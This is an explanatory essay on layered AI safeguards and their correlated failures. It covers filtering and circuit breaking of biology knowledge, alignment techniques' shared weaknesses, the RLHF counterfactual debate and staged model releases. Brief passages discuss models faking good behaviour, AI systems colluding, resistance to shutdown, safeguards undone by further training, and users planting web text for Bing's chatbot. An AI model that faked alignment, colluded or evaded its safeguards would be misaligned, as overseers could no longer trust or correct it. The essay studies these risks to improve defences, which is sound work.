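Here n is the number of dangerous requests the company expects, h is the average harm if one succeeds, m is the share that the other layers miss, and c is the share of those missed requests that this layer would stop. With independent failures, m is 0.1 and c is 0.9, so the layer prevents 9% of the possible harm. With identical failures, c is 0. The layer's overall catch rate is 90% in both cases, so a company can't work out c from that rate alone.

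The number of requests each layer catches doesn't show how much difference that layer makes. If the filter checks requests first and passes on only what it misses, it will catch 9,000 and the model will catch 900. Reversing the order reverses the counts, although neither layer has become better or worse and removing either would still let through 900 more requests.

The failures of real layers are usually neither independent nor completely overlapping, because some requests are hard for any safeguard to recognise. Suppose each of two layers misses 5% of the easy requests, which make up 80% of the total, and 30% of the hard ones. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if the layers are independent within each group, the share of requests that gets past both is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.02, or 2%, which is twice the 1% obtained by multiplying the overall miss rates.

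Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula for an AI that writes software and another that checks it. For two safeguards with chances a and b of missing a given request, it becomes:

P(both miss) = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

E is the average over all requests, and the covariance, Cov, is positive when the same requests tend to be hard for both layers. Ghanem suggests dividing the actual rate of joint failure by the rate that independence predicts. The ratio is 1 for independent layers, 2 in the example with easy and hard requests, and 10 when two layers with 10% miss rates overlap completely. If each layer is strong where the other is weak, the ratio falls below 1 and the second layer lowers the failure rate by more than 9 percentage points.

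### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions would fail independently. The system would run them all and use the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted program.

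Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. Eight programs failed on two of the tests.

The results for individual pairs show that a program's overall reliability is a poor guide to its value as a backup. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and an Irvine program with 936 failures failed on all of those tests too. Another Irvine program was the least reliable, with 9,656 failures, but it shared only 36 with the Virginia program. If one correct answer had been enough, as it is when either of two safeguards can block a request, the least reliable program would have covered 287 of the Virginia program's failures, while the Irvine program that was ten times as reliable would have covered none. The benefit can also be one-way, since the Virginia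 program would have covered 613 of the more reliable Irvine program's 936 failures.

About half the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one programmer forgot one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may remove one-off mistakes and leave the common ones. If the second explanation is right, improving all of a laboratory's safeguards against the same test set may lower each one's miss rate but make the remaining failures overlap more.

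Redundancy can still be useful. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed together, so a vote among all of them would have been right every time. Knight and Leveson concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, and they advised against relying on the method where lives are at stake until there was more evidence.

Few projects could afford even three versions at the time. AI has since made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with them again. Ghanem reports that two preprints from 2026 repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and found substantial shared failure. Ghanem argues that buying from different suppliers may not solve this, because rival companies train their models on overlapping public data. A chatbot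 and its filter may also fail together if the filter is a language model. A fixed rule or keyword list is cruder, but it is more likely to fail on different requests than the chatbot does.

### Filtered data and circuit breaking

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested two safeguards against dangerous biological knowledge, separately and together. The first, *data filtering*, removes documents on the subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. The second, *circuit breaking*, is extra training that teaches a finished model to scramble its internal processing when the subject comes up. A stronger version of circuit breaking also trains the model while disturbing its internal state.

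They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the filtering. This let them attribute differences between the models to the missing data, which is rarely possible with commercial models. Their strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8% to 9% of the total.

To measure the result, they used multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. They excluded questions that other models could answer without seeing the question itself, because on the original test simply choosing the longest answer scored 46%. Guessing scores about 25%. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page on which the research group published its models, gives these averages:

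| Safeguards | Biology proxy score (lower is safer) | General ability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Filter and circuit breaking | 25.6% | 52.6% |
| Stronger circuit breaking | 25.9% | 56.4% |
| Filter and stronger circuit breaking | 25.9% | 56.6% |

The filter lowers the biology score by 9.8 points when it is the only safeguard, by 3.7 points on top of ordinary circuit breaking, and by less than 0.1 on top of the stronger version. Each of the two tests behind these averages has about a thousand questions, so the last figure is indistinguishable from zero. The stronger circuit breaking had already brought the score almost down to guessing, which left the tests little room to show what a second safeguard could add. A company that saw only this table might reasonably miss this and skip the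 filter.

The ranking changed when the researchers trained the finished models further. Training on unrelated text soon undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' biology scores. Even after 10,000 steps of training on biology papers, the filtered models scored below the original unfiltered model.

The filter had a different weakness. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the work, reports that filtered models did almost as well as unfiltered ones when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Models with circuit breaking did much worse, which is the safer result here, and adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave it the same protection. The combination also beat the filter alone on two other stress tests. But no model withstood further training combined with a passage containing the answer.

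The filter's value as a backup therefore depends on who controls the model. A company that keeps the model on its own servers decides whether anyone can train it further, and circuit breaking may prevent most of the harm. If the company publishes the model for download, anyone can retrain it, and the filter may soon be the only safeguard left.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents full of false biology to the filtered training data. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the biology score. So adding a safeguard can fail to help or even make things worse.

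These models were small and had not been trained as chatbots, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from helping someone cause harm. The blocklist and the test questions also came from the same collection of scientific papers. If that collection omits a dangerous topic, the filter will let through text about it and the test will not detect the mistake.

### Alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

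The same question arises for the techniques that developers use, or hope to use, to make models safe in the first place. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven such techniques against seven *failure modes*, meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. In the paper's opening example, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they will all fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

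Four of the techniques fit easily into current practice. In training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. In training on AI feedback, another model rates the answers. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In representation engineering, which includes circuit breaking, developers find and alter the internal patterns behind a behaviour. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, would take more work to combine with these.

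| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback and weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept much extra cost | Safe | Safe | Unclear | Safe |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | At risk | At risk | At risk | Safe |
| Models learn early on to fake good behaviour | At risk | At risk | Safe | At risk |
| AI systems collude | Safe | At risk | At risk | Safe |
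| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | At risk | At risk | At risk | Safe |
| Checking work is no easier than doing it | At risk | At risk | At risk | Safe |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven weaknesses, so using all three protects much less than using three techniques with different weaknesses would. Debate and representation engineering share only one, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. Knight and Leveson's least reliable program is an example, since it was the better backup of the two.

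The remaining two techniques are more radical. One is to build an AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, and the other is to have people split every hard task into easier pieces for weaker AIs to learn from. Dung and Mai think both avoid most of these weaknesses but would cost more than companies are likely to pay. Some of their ratings for both techniques differ between the text and the summary table.

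Dung and Mai stress that all these ratings are judgements, but at least one looks doubtful. They count representation engineering as safe when narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, because developers could use it to suppress the internal patterns responsible. But O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking wears off under further training, even on unrelated text, so the safeguard might be gone before anyone needs it. Two techniques that share a weakness, such as vulnerability to collusion, might still fail in different cases.

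A company handles enough requests to measure how often two filters miss the same one, but it can't measure most of these conditions that way. If advanced models learn early to fake good behaviour, that could undermine every technique marked "at risk" in that row at once, and the company couldn't have predicted it from any record of ordinary requests.

### A safeguard with no recorded catches

Suppose a main filter normally stops every dangerous request, but each year there is a 2% chance that a faulty update disables it for a week, during which 200 dangerous requests would arrive. A backup that stops 90% of them prevents an average of 0.02 × 200 × 0.9 = 3.6 successful requests a year. If each one could do serious harm, that may easily justify the backup's cost. Yet the chance that the backup catches nothing in five years is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so the company should expect an empty record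 even if the backup is worth having.

A useless backup would also produce an empty record, so the company needs to know how many dangerous requests got past the other layers to reach it. If none did, the record is no evidence either way. If 300 did and the backup stopped none, the company can be about 95% confident that it stops fewer than 1% of such requests.

A better log would record whether each layer flagged each request, including requests that another layer had already blocked. The company could then count the requests that only one layer caught. The log still wouldn't reveal dangerous requests that every layer missed, so the company would have to add test requests it knows are dangerous. Ghanem recommends choosing test cases independently of the system under test, since otherwise they may leave out the same dangers the system misses. The company should also repeat the test with the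 other layers switched off or weakened, because those are the conditions in which a backup has to work.

A safeguard is probably not worth keeping if, across a large and varied set of tests, the other layers catch everything it catches, and this stays true under each plausible way they might fail. The *Deep Ignorance* results show why the second condition is necessary, because on the standard test alone, the filter looked useless next to the stronger circuit breaking. Nobody can list every way the other layers might fail, so the case for removal also depends on the safeguard's drawbacks. Two layers that each mistakenly block 1% of harmless requests, independently of each other, will together block almost 2%, and if both layers catch exactly the same harmful requests, the extra refusals add no protection.

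A company can sometimes hold a safeguard in reserve. Dung and Mai suggest doing this with some alignment methods, such as training models not to resist being shut down, in case such resistance becomes a serious problem. Some safeguards may also have empty logs because people who know about them don't attempt what they block. Test requests can't measure this deterrence, so the company would have to compare how many attempts it saw before and after it announced the safeguard.

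## Training on human feedback: would it have been invented anyway?

In early 2023, AI safety researchers argued about what would have happened without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which some of them had helped develop. OpenAI had used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which the bank UBS estimated had 100 million monthly users two months after its release. Some thought RLHF had set off a commercial race, while others thought somebody would soon have developed it anyway.

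Without further training, a language model only continues text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave George W. Bush's name and then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A tuned version answered in a full sentence and added the dates of Bush's presidency.

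The cheaper way to get such answers is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good answers and train the model to imitate them. In RLHF, people compare pairs of the model's own answers. The developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second network that gives each answer a score r. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), so equal scores mean 50% and a one-point lead means about 73%. The developers then adjust the chatbot by trial and error until its answers score highly.

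Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and explained why in a January 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it on those judgements. Simple versions might well fail, since consequences are hard to judge and a deceptive system could do damage before anyone corrected it. But researchers could hardly study better versions, such as ones in which AI systems help the human judges, until the basic one worked. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers thought it impractical to train on expensive human ratings.

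### The dispute of 2023

In his post, Christiano answered the charge that this work had hastened dangerous AI by making AI more profitable. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because imitation worked nearly as well, and that the more important RLHF became, the more certain it was that others would develop it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Habryka argued that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and credited RLHF with most of that. Habryka also denied that the outcome was overdetermined, arguing that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF in the year and a half between the two releases (the gap was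 closer to two and a half years). Anthropic had set it up, but many of its staff came from OpenAI.

Christiano thought ChatGPT had become popular for reasons other than training on human feedback. OpenAI had designed it for conversation with ordinary users and made it easy to try, and few people had noticed how much language models had improved since 2020. The public would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared. Christiano thought a chatbot that had only learned to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

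### Two versions of GPT-3.5, and Bing

OpenAI had trained two versions of GPT-3.5 that came close to a controlled comparison, text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback, because both versions learned from it. The older version had learned to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so only the reinforcement learning was new. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two. One participant in the thread also objected that average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a model behaves when hostile users try to make it misbehave, which matters a great deal to a large company's reputation.

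Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, seemed to provide the missing test in February 2023, when it gave users hostile and erratic replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that RLHF determined whether a company could sell the product. But Branwen was only guessing, and Bing had other problems. It repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though those models had no RLHF, so Microsoft may have trained it badly. Bing could also search the web, and some users planted text there for it to find.

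Another participant suggested that RLHF improves good answers only a little but prevents many bad ones, and that companies decide whether to launch a product based largely on its bad answers. If so, Christiano and Habryka could both have been right about the evidence they cited.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, reopened the dispute in *What just happened?* (2026) and sided with Habryka. He cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. He assumes the larger model had supervised fine-tuning. But OpenAI's headline comparison was with GPT-3 as originally trained, and InstructGPT had supervised fine-tuning before its reinforcement learning. The result shows that the two steps together are powerful, but not how much of the gain came from the reinforcement learning.

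### Who else would have done it?

When asked who would have built ChatGPT without the safety researchers' RLHF work, Christiano named John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI had probably built it. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought he would obviously have done "this or something else equally good". Habryka was not convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. An RLHF team at a company with no ties to Christiano's team would be stronger evidence.

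Ngo's account makes such a team harder to find. Schulman had led WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, and had presented it as alignment work, arguing that models that can look things up will be more honest. Several alignment researchers joined for that reason, and ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. At DeepMind, the team that built Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, worked under Geoffrey Irving, who had led the language model work on RLHF at OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, later admitted, "I thought it wouldn't work because just using RL seemed too easy." The team went ahead anyway, and Hassabis came to think that a real chatbot needed RLHF.

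As with GPT-2's backup heads, whether RLHF would have been invented anyway depends on how much we remove at once. OpenAI would still have had Irving and Schulman without Christiano, but it is hard to name a team that would have had RLHF working by 2022 if we remove everyone who took it up partly for safety reasons.

Training practice since then supports each side on a different point. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* (2023) already described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning leading language models, so companies did not settle for imitation. But they found substitutes for parts of RLHF. Anthropic replaced many of the human raters with AI models, much as Christiano had thought possible. Direct preference optimization, published in 2023, trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its inventors derived it from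 the mathematics of RLHF, though, so it is poor evidence of what would have existed without RLHF. Companies kept training on preferences, which suggests that doing so works better than imitation alone, but does not suggest that a chatbot trained by imitation would have failed in 2022.

### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. If ChatGPT mattered that much, then so did GPT-3, the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions and much else, and their combined effects would far exceed the whole variation in AI investment. Christiano later withdrew part of this objection because the variances of independent effects add up, rather than their sizes. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent factors could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

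It turned out that Habryka was counting all the world's investment in AI in 2023, including spending inside companies such as Google, and put the total at $200–500 billion. Ten billion is 2–5% of that, and Christiano was willing to accept an effect of that size. The dollar estimate had not changed, but it looked much smaller as a share of the total. That total was doubtful, though, and another participant expected the major companies to invest only about $50 billion in AI that year, of which $10 billion would be a fifth.

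Christiano then estimated that 2–5% more investment would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. After accounting for all other effects, Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that the extra money was unusually likely to go into work on AGI and that ChatGPT might have made the race much worse.

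These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks by Habryka's own figures. Half of Christiano's range is two weeks at most, and Christiano would have put RLHF's share lower. In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that their own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

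All these numbers are guesses. The enormous growth in AI spending since then doesn't settle the matter, because Christiano expected the public to discover language models soon anyway.

### What being first is worth

*Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing, and how soon. It can be put into a simple formula. Let B be the monthly benefit of having a technique, s the share of that benefit that existing methods would provide without it, and M the number of months until somebody else develops it. Being first adds B × (1 − s) each month until the substitute arrives, so

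value of being first = B × (1 − s) × M

Both of Christiano's main claims make this smaller. M is small if others would soon have developed RLHF, and s is close to 1 if imitation works nearly as well.

Suppose a technique is worth 10 units a month and existing methods would provide 6 of them. Being first is then worth 4 units a month. Nobody knows when a rival would have developed it, so an evaluator has to average over the possibilities:

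| Months until a substitute | Probability | Months × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 18 | 30% | 5.4 |
| 60 | 20% | 12.0 |
| Average | | 20.4 |

The expected value is 4 × 20.4 = 81.6 units. An evaluator who used only the most likely wait, six months, would get 24. More than half the expected value comes from the one-in-five chance that nobody else would have developed the technique for five years. Even someone who is fairly sure a rival was close behind should therefore not treat the work as worthless.

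The formula also applies to harm. If the technique also does H units of harm a month, and existing methods would do the same share of it, the value becomes (B − H) × (1 − s) × M. A shorter wait brings the total closer to zero but never changes its sign. Habryka complained that people had defended RLHF research by arguing both that it would probably not have happened without them and that it could not matter much commercially, since otherwise companies would already have been working on it. Another participant argued that if others would have done the research anyway, it must have been neutral overall. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters."

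Christiano also had a reason to expect the benefits to last longer than the harms. Safety researchers developed RLHF before it was commercially important, and companies would have developed it once it was. Suppose the safety researchers had it three years before companies needed it, and companies would have taken three months to catch up. Researchers then gain 39 months to study the technique, while the commercial race speeds up by only three. This reply depends on companies catching up that quickly, which in turn depends on the rival teams that nobody could identify.

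The formula also leaves out any effects of an early start that may last after the substitute arrives. Christiano argued that if RLHF had been held back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. On this view, slower progress later would offset some of the acceleration from RLHF. Ngo replies that work usually builds on earlier work, so starting sooner means getting further, and that safety researchers have used Christiano's kind of argument to justify speeding up one ingredient of AI after another. Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) likewise argues that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

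An evaluator also has to decide where the people and money would have gone instead. Scott Alexander guessed in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) that removing any one AI company would slow progress by less than 10%, because its staff would move to competitors and cloud providers would find other customers.

### Lewis on when and how

Christiano's reply about doing things sooner and differently resembles the theory of causation that Lewis adopted in his 2000 paper *Causation as Influence*. Lewis proposed that one event influences another if a range of small changes to whether, when or how the first happens would change whether, when or how the second happens. A cause is connected to its outcome by a chain of such influences. If Suzy had thrown her rock a little earlier or harder, the bottle would have broken earlier or into different pieces. Similar changes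 to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause of the shattering, although the bottle would have broken without it.

By this standard, the RLHF researchers certainly had an effect. If they had made different choices, ChatGPT would have appeared at a different time and answered differently, even if some other popular chatbot would have followed within a year.

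The usual objection is that this makes nearly everything a cause. In 1986, Lewis had rejected very fine descriptions of events for much the same reason. In his example, someone eats a large dinner and then a poisoned pudding. The full stomach slows the poison and slightly delays the death. If the exact time is essential to that death, the dinner is one of its causes, which Lewis considered plainly wrong. His 2000 theory faces a similar problem, since Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's. Lewis answered that influence comes in degrees and that people may ignore very small amounts.

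Whether RLHF made a difference depends on how the outcome is described. If the outcome is "a popular chatbot exists by 2025", RLHF probably made no difference. If it is "OpenAI releases ChatGPT on 30 November 2022", RLHF made a difference, but so did anyone whose absence would have delayed the launch by a day. An evaluator can make the answer less dependent on wording by asking how many months earlier the chatbot arrived because of RLHF, and how much better or worse it was, instead of asking for a yes or no.

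### Inventions made twice

Historical evidence suggests that someone else often does make the same discovery. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They took this as evidence that inventions depend heavily on existing knowledge. In the early 1960s the sociologist Robert Merton, working with Elinor Barber, studied 264 such cases and argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. Merton thought that many discoveries credited to one person would have been made by several if rivals had not abandoned their work on learning that someone had beaten them to it. Such cases are examples of early preemption, like Lewis's case of the assassins.

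But the gaps between independent discoveries of the same thing were often long. About a fifth of Merton's cases fell within a single year, while about a third spanned ten years or more. One person can therefore bring an inevitable discovery forward by a decade. We also cannot tell from these lists how often someone else would have made a discovery, because they leave out every discovery that nobody repeated.

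Merton's cases of multiple discovery had to be independent, and the spread of RLHF mostly was not. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all used it by the end of 2022, but former OpenAI staff had taken it to the other two. Training models to follow instructions by imitation is a better example, since several groups published work on it at about the same time as InstructGPT. Other inventors are easier to find when an invention is described more broadly.

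### A burden of proof for preemption

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, proposes that "preemption requires proof". An evaluator should count something as a contributor if it would have been decisive in the absence of some of the known causes, unless another fact, not itself one of the causes, shows that something blocked it. For example, the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle proves that his throw did not help to break it.

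In Dyrkolbotn's main example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full one, and Bob dies. Halpern's modified definition of an actual cause does not count Jane's dose even as part of the cause, because Julie's dose was enough to kill Bob and he would have lived without it. But if Julie could only have chosen between half a dose and a full one, the same definition makes Jane's dose part of the cause. It does the same if Mary and Mia replace Julie and each give 99% of a lethal dose, although Jane's dose is then a smaller share of the poison. Dyrkolbotn sees no good reason for these differences. Nothing shows that Julie's poison stopped Jane's from working, so by default Jane contributed to the death.

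Even if Christiano was right that a chat interface and the improvements in GPT-3.5 would have been enough to make ChatGPT a success, RLHF still contributed under Dyrkolbotn's principle, because it shaped the answers that millions of people read and nothing blocked its effect. This is compatible with Christiano's estimate of the counterfactual impact, since a contributor may change the result very little. One might instead conclude that RLHF contributed nothing, just as Jane contributed nothing under Halpern's definition.

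The principle does not strictly cover a rival team that never started work, but it seems reasonable to ask for similar evidence, such as a prototype. Google's LaMDA, which existed in early 2022, meets that standard for a chatbot trained by imitation. For RLHF itself, Christiano mainly offered his judgement of what Schulman would have done and the argument that companies develop what they need. The case for a somewhat worse substitute is therefore stronger than the case for an equally good one, so s in the formula may be fairly high even though M is very uncertain.

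### A world without early safety advocates

Larger reconstructions are harder to check. In October 2025 David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, imagined a world in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, never talked to Hassabis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom or OpenAI's Sam Altman. Some people blame Yudkowsky and other early advocates for speeding up AI by inspiring the companies that now lead it. Manheim thought these critics overlooked the advocates' influence on how those companies treat safety.

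In Manheim's story, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Cloud companies sell language models as dull office software, and almost nobody collects human preference data, because it is expensive. Reinforcement learning from human preferences gets serious attention only around 2026, as a way to reduce customer complaints. Companies then discover how much better large models are, and by that time they have plenty of money and computer chips. By 2028 AI has largely caught up with a well-known forecast for the real world, but far less work has been done on safety.

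One reader thought the real alternative would look much more like the actual world, perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025. The reader argued that thinking machines were already familiar from science fiction, chess computers and the Turing test, and that Yudkowsky had mostly helped founders and funders find each other a little sooner. Manheim objected that this treats technology as predetermined, and said solar power had languished for a couple of decades when there was little excitement about it. Another reader suggested that companion chatbots such as Replika might have led to large language models anyway. Manheim replied that Replika's early technology had not scaled well and that the company had soon switched to a model based on GPT-2. But GPT-2 came from OpenAI, which does not exist in the story, so we can't infer much from Replika's actual history about what it would have done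 there.

Manheim said the story was not evidence. It also depends on many separate guesses, including one in which European regulators push the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines to license its technology. If a story has ten such steps, and each is 80% likely given those before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Its broad conclusion could still be right, since other events might lead to the same outcome, but the details add no support. Some parts have better backing. Language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, without any connection to alignment work, so it probably would have appeared in Manheim's world too. It is much less certain how soon somebody would then have spent millions of dollars on making it larger, and the disagreement between Manheim and the first reader depends largely on that.

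## Holding back a model that a rival will release

A developer deciding whether to release a new model has to predict what its rivals will do next, whereas the people who argued about RLHF had to guess what rivals would have done in the past. If a rival is about to release something equally dangerous, a developer that holds back may lose users and revenue without preventing any harm. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos in 2026, even though both expected others to catch up.

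### GPT-2 in four stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or automate spam. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce and publish the model themselves, but thought that holding it back would limit how many could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

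| Month in 2019 | Parameters in OpenAI's release | What others could do by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could train a model about as good as this one |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size model |
| November | 1.5 billion | Anyone could download a full-size replication |

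The replication appeared in August, soon after OpenAI's third release. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained that two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling had trained the model by adapting another project's code. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. They argued that it was reasonable to publish their model because many others could also replicate OpenAI's model, and because large language models were the best available defence against machine-written text.

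By the but-for test, OpenAI's restraint between August and November therefore prevented very little. In November OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, but said it had kept to its plan to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

OpenAI's technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), found minimal evidence of misuse. With the final release, OpenAI said it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no actual cases, and that it could not know about every threat. The staged release may not be the reason. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse even after the Brown model appeared, so perhaps few people wanted to misuse a model of that quality, in which case the staged release had little misuse to prevent.

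### Claude Mythos and a 16-day lead

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It offered these groups up to $100 million of free use.

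Anthropic argued that attackers with such a model could do severe damage, and that similar abilities would soon spread to developers who might not be careful with them. It wanted defenders to have a head start. It also hoped to release models of this class once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT users 16 days later, on 23 April, and to software developers the next day. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the public version had stricter blocks on risky cybersecurity requests than earlier models, while verified defenders could apply for a version with fewer restrictions.

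*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. Both models did far better than the earlier trend had predicted, so GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos Preview, though somewhat weaker. But the results do not show how much of GPT-5.5's ability an ordinary user could use despite OpenAI's blocks.

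Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that Fable 5 would redirect most high-risk requests about biology or cybersecurity to a weaker model. An Anthropic executive said the company was releasing Fable 5 then because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Vetted partners received a separate model, Mythos 5.

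Anthropic has kept this arrangement. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. In April Anthropic was withholding a model, but now it withholds only the version without the blocks.

### Marginal risk

The *marginal risk* of a release is the risk it adds to what is already possible without it:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without the release

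This is counterfactual impact applied to a harm. OpenAI reasoned in a similar way in November 2019 about whether to publish the full GPT-2 model. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Since the 774-million version was already public, the full model seemed to add little, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to publish.

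One problem with using marginal risk is that each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each allows itself any release that adds at most 2 units of risk. If each model adds 2, every release passes, but total risk rises by 20. When the harm is overdetermined, every release has a marginal risk of zero.

The baseline also depends on timing. A developer that compares its model only with what is public today will overestimate the lasting effect of releasing it, because rivals may catch up in a month. But if the developer counts every model it expects rivals to release, and some are not released, it will underestimate the effect.

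### Clauses for when a rival goes first

Several developers have written marginal risk into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its plan for handling AI abilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI announced the April 2025 version, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first do the following:

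- confirm rigorously that the level of risk in the world had changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on threats from advanced AI. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and published a second framework explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

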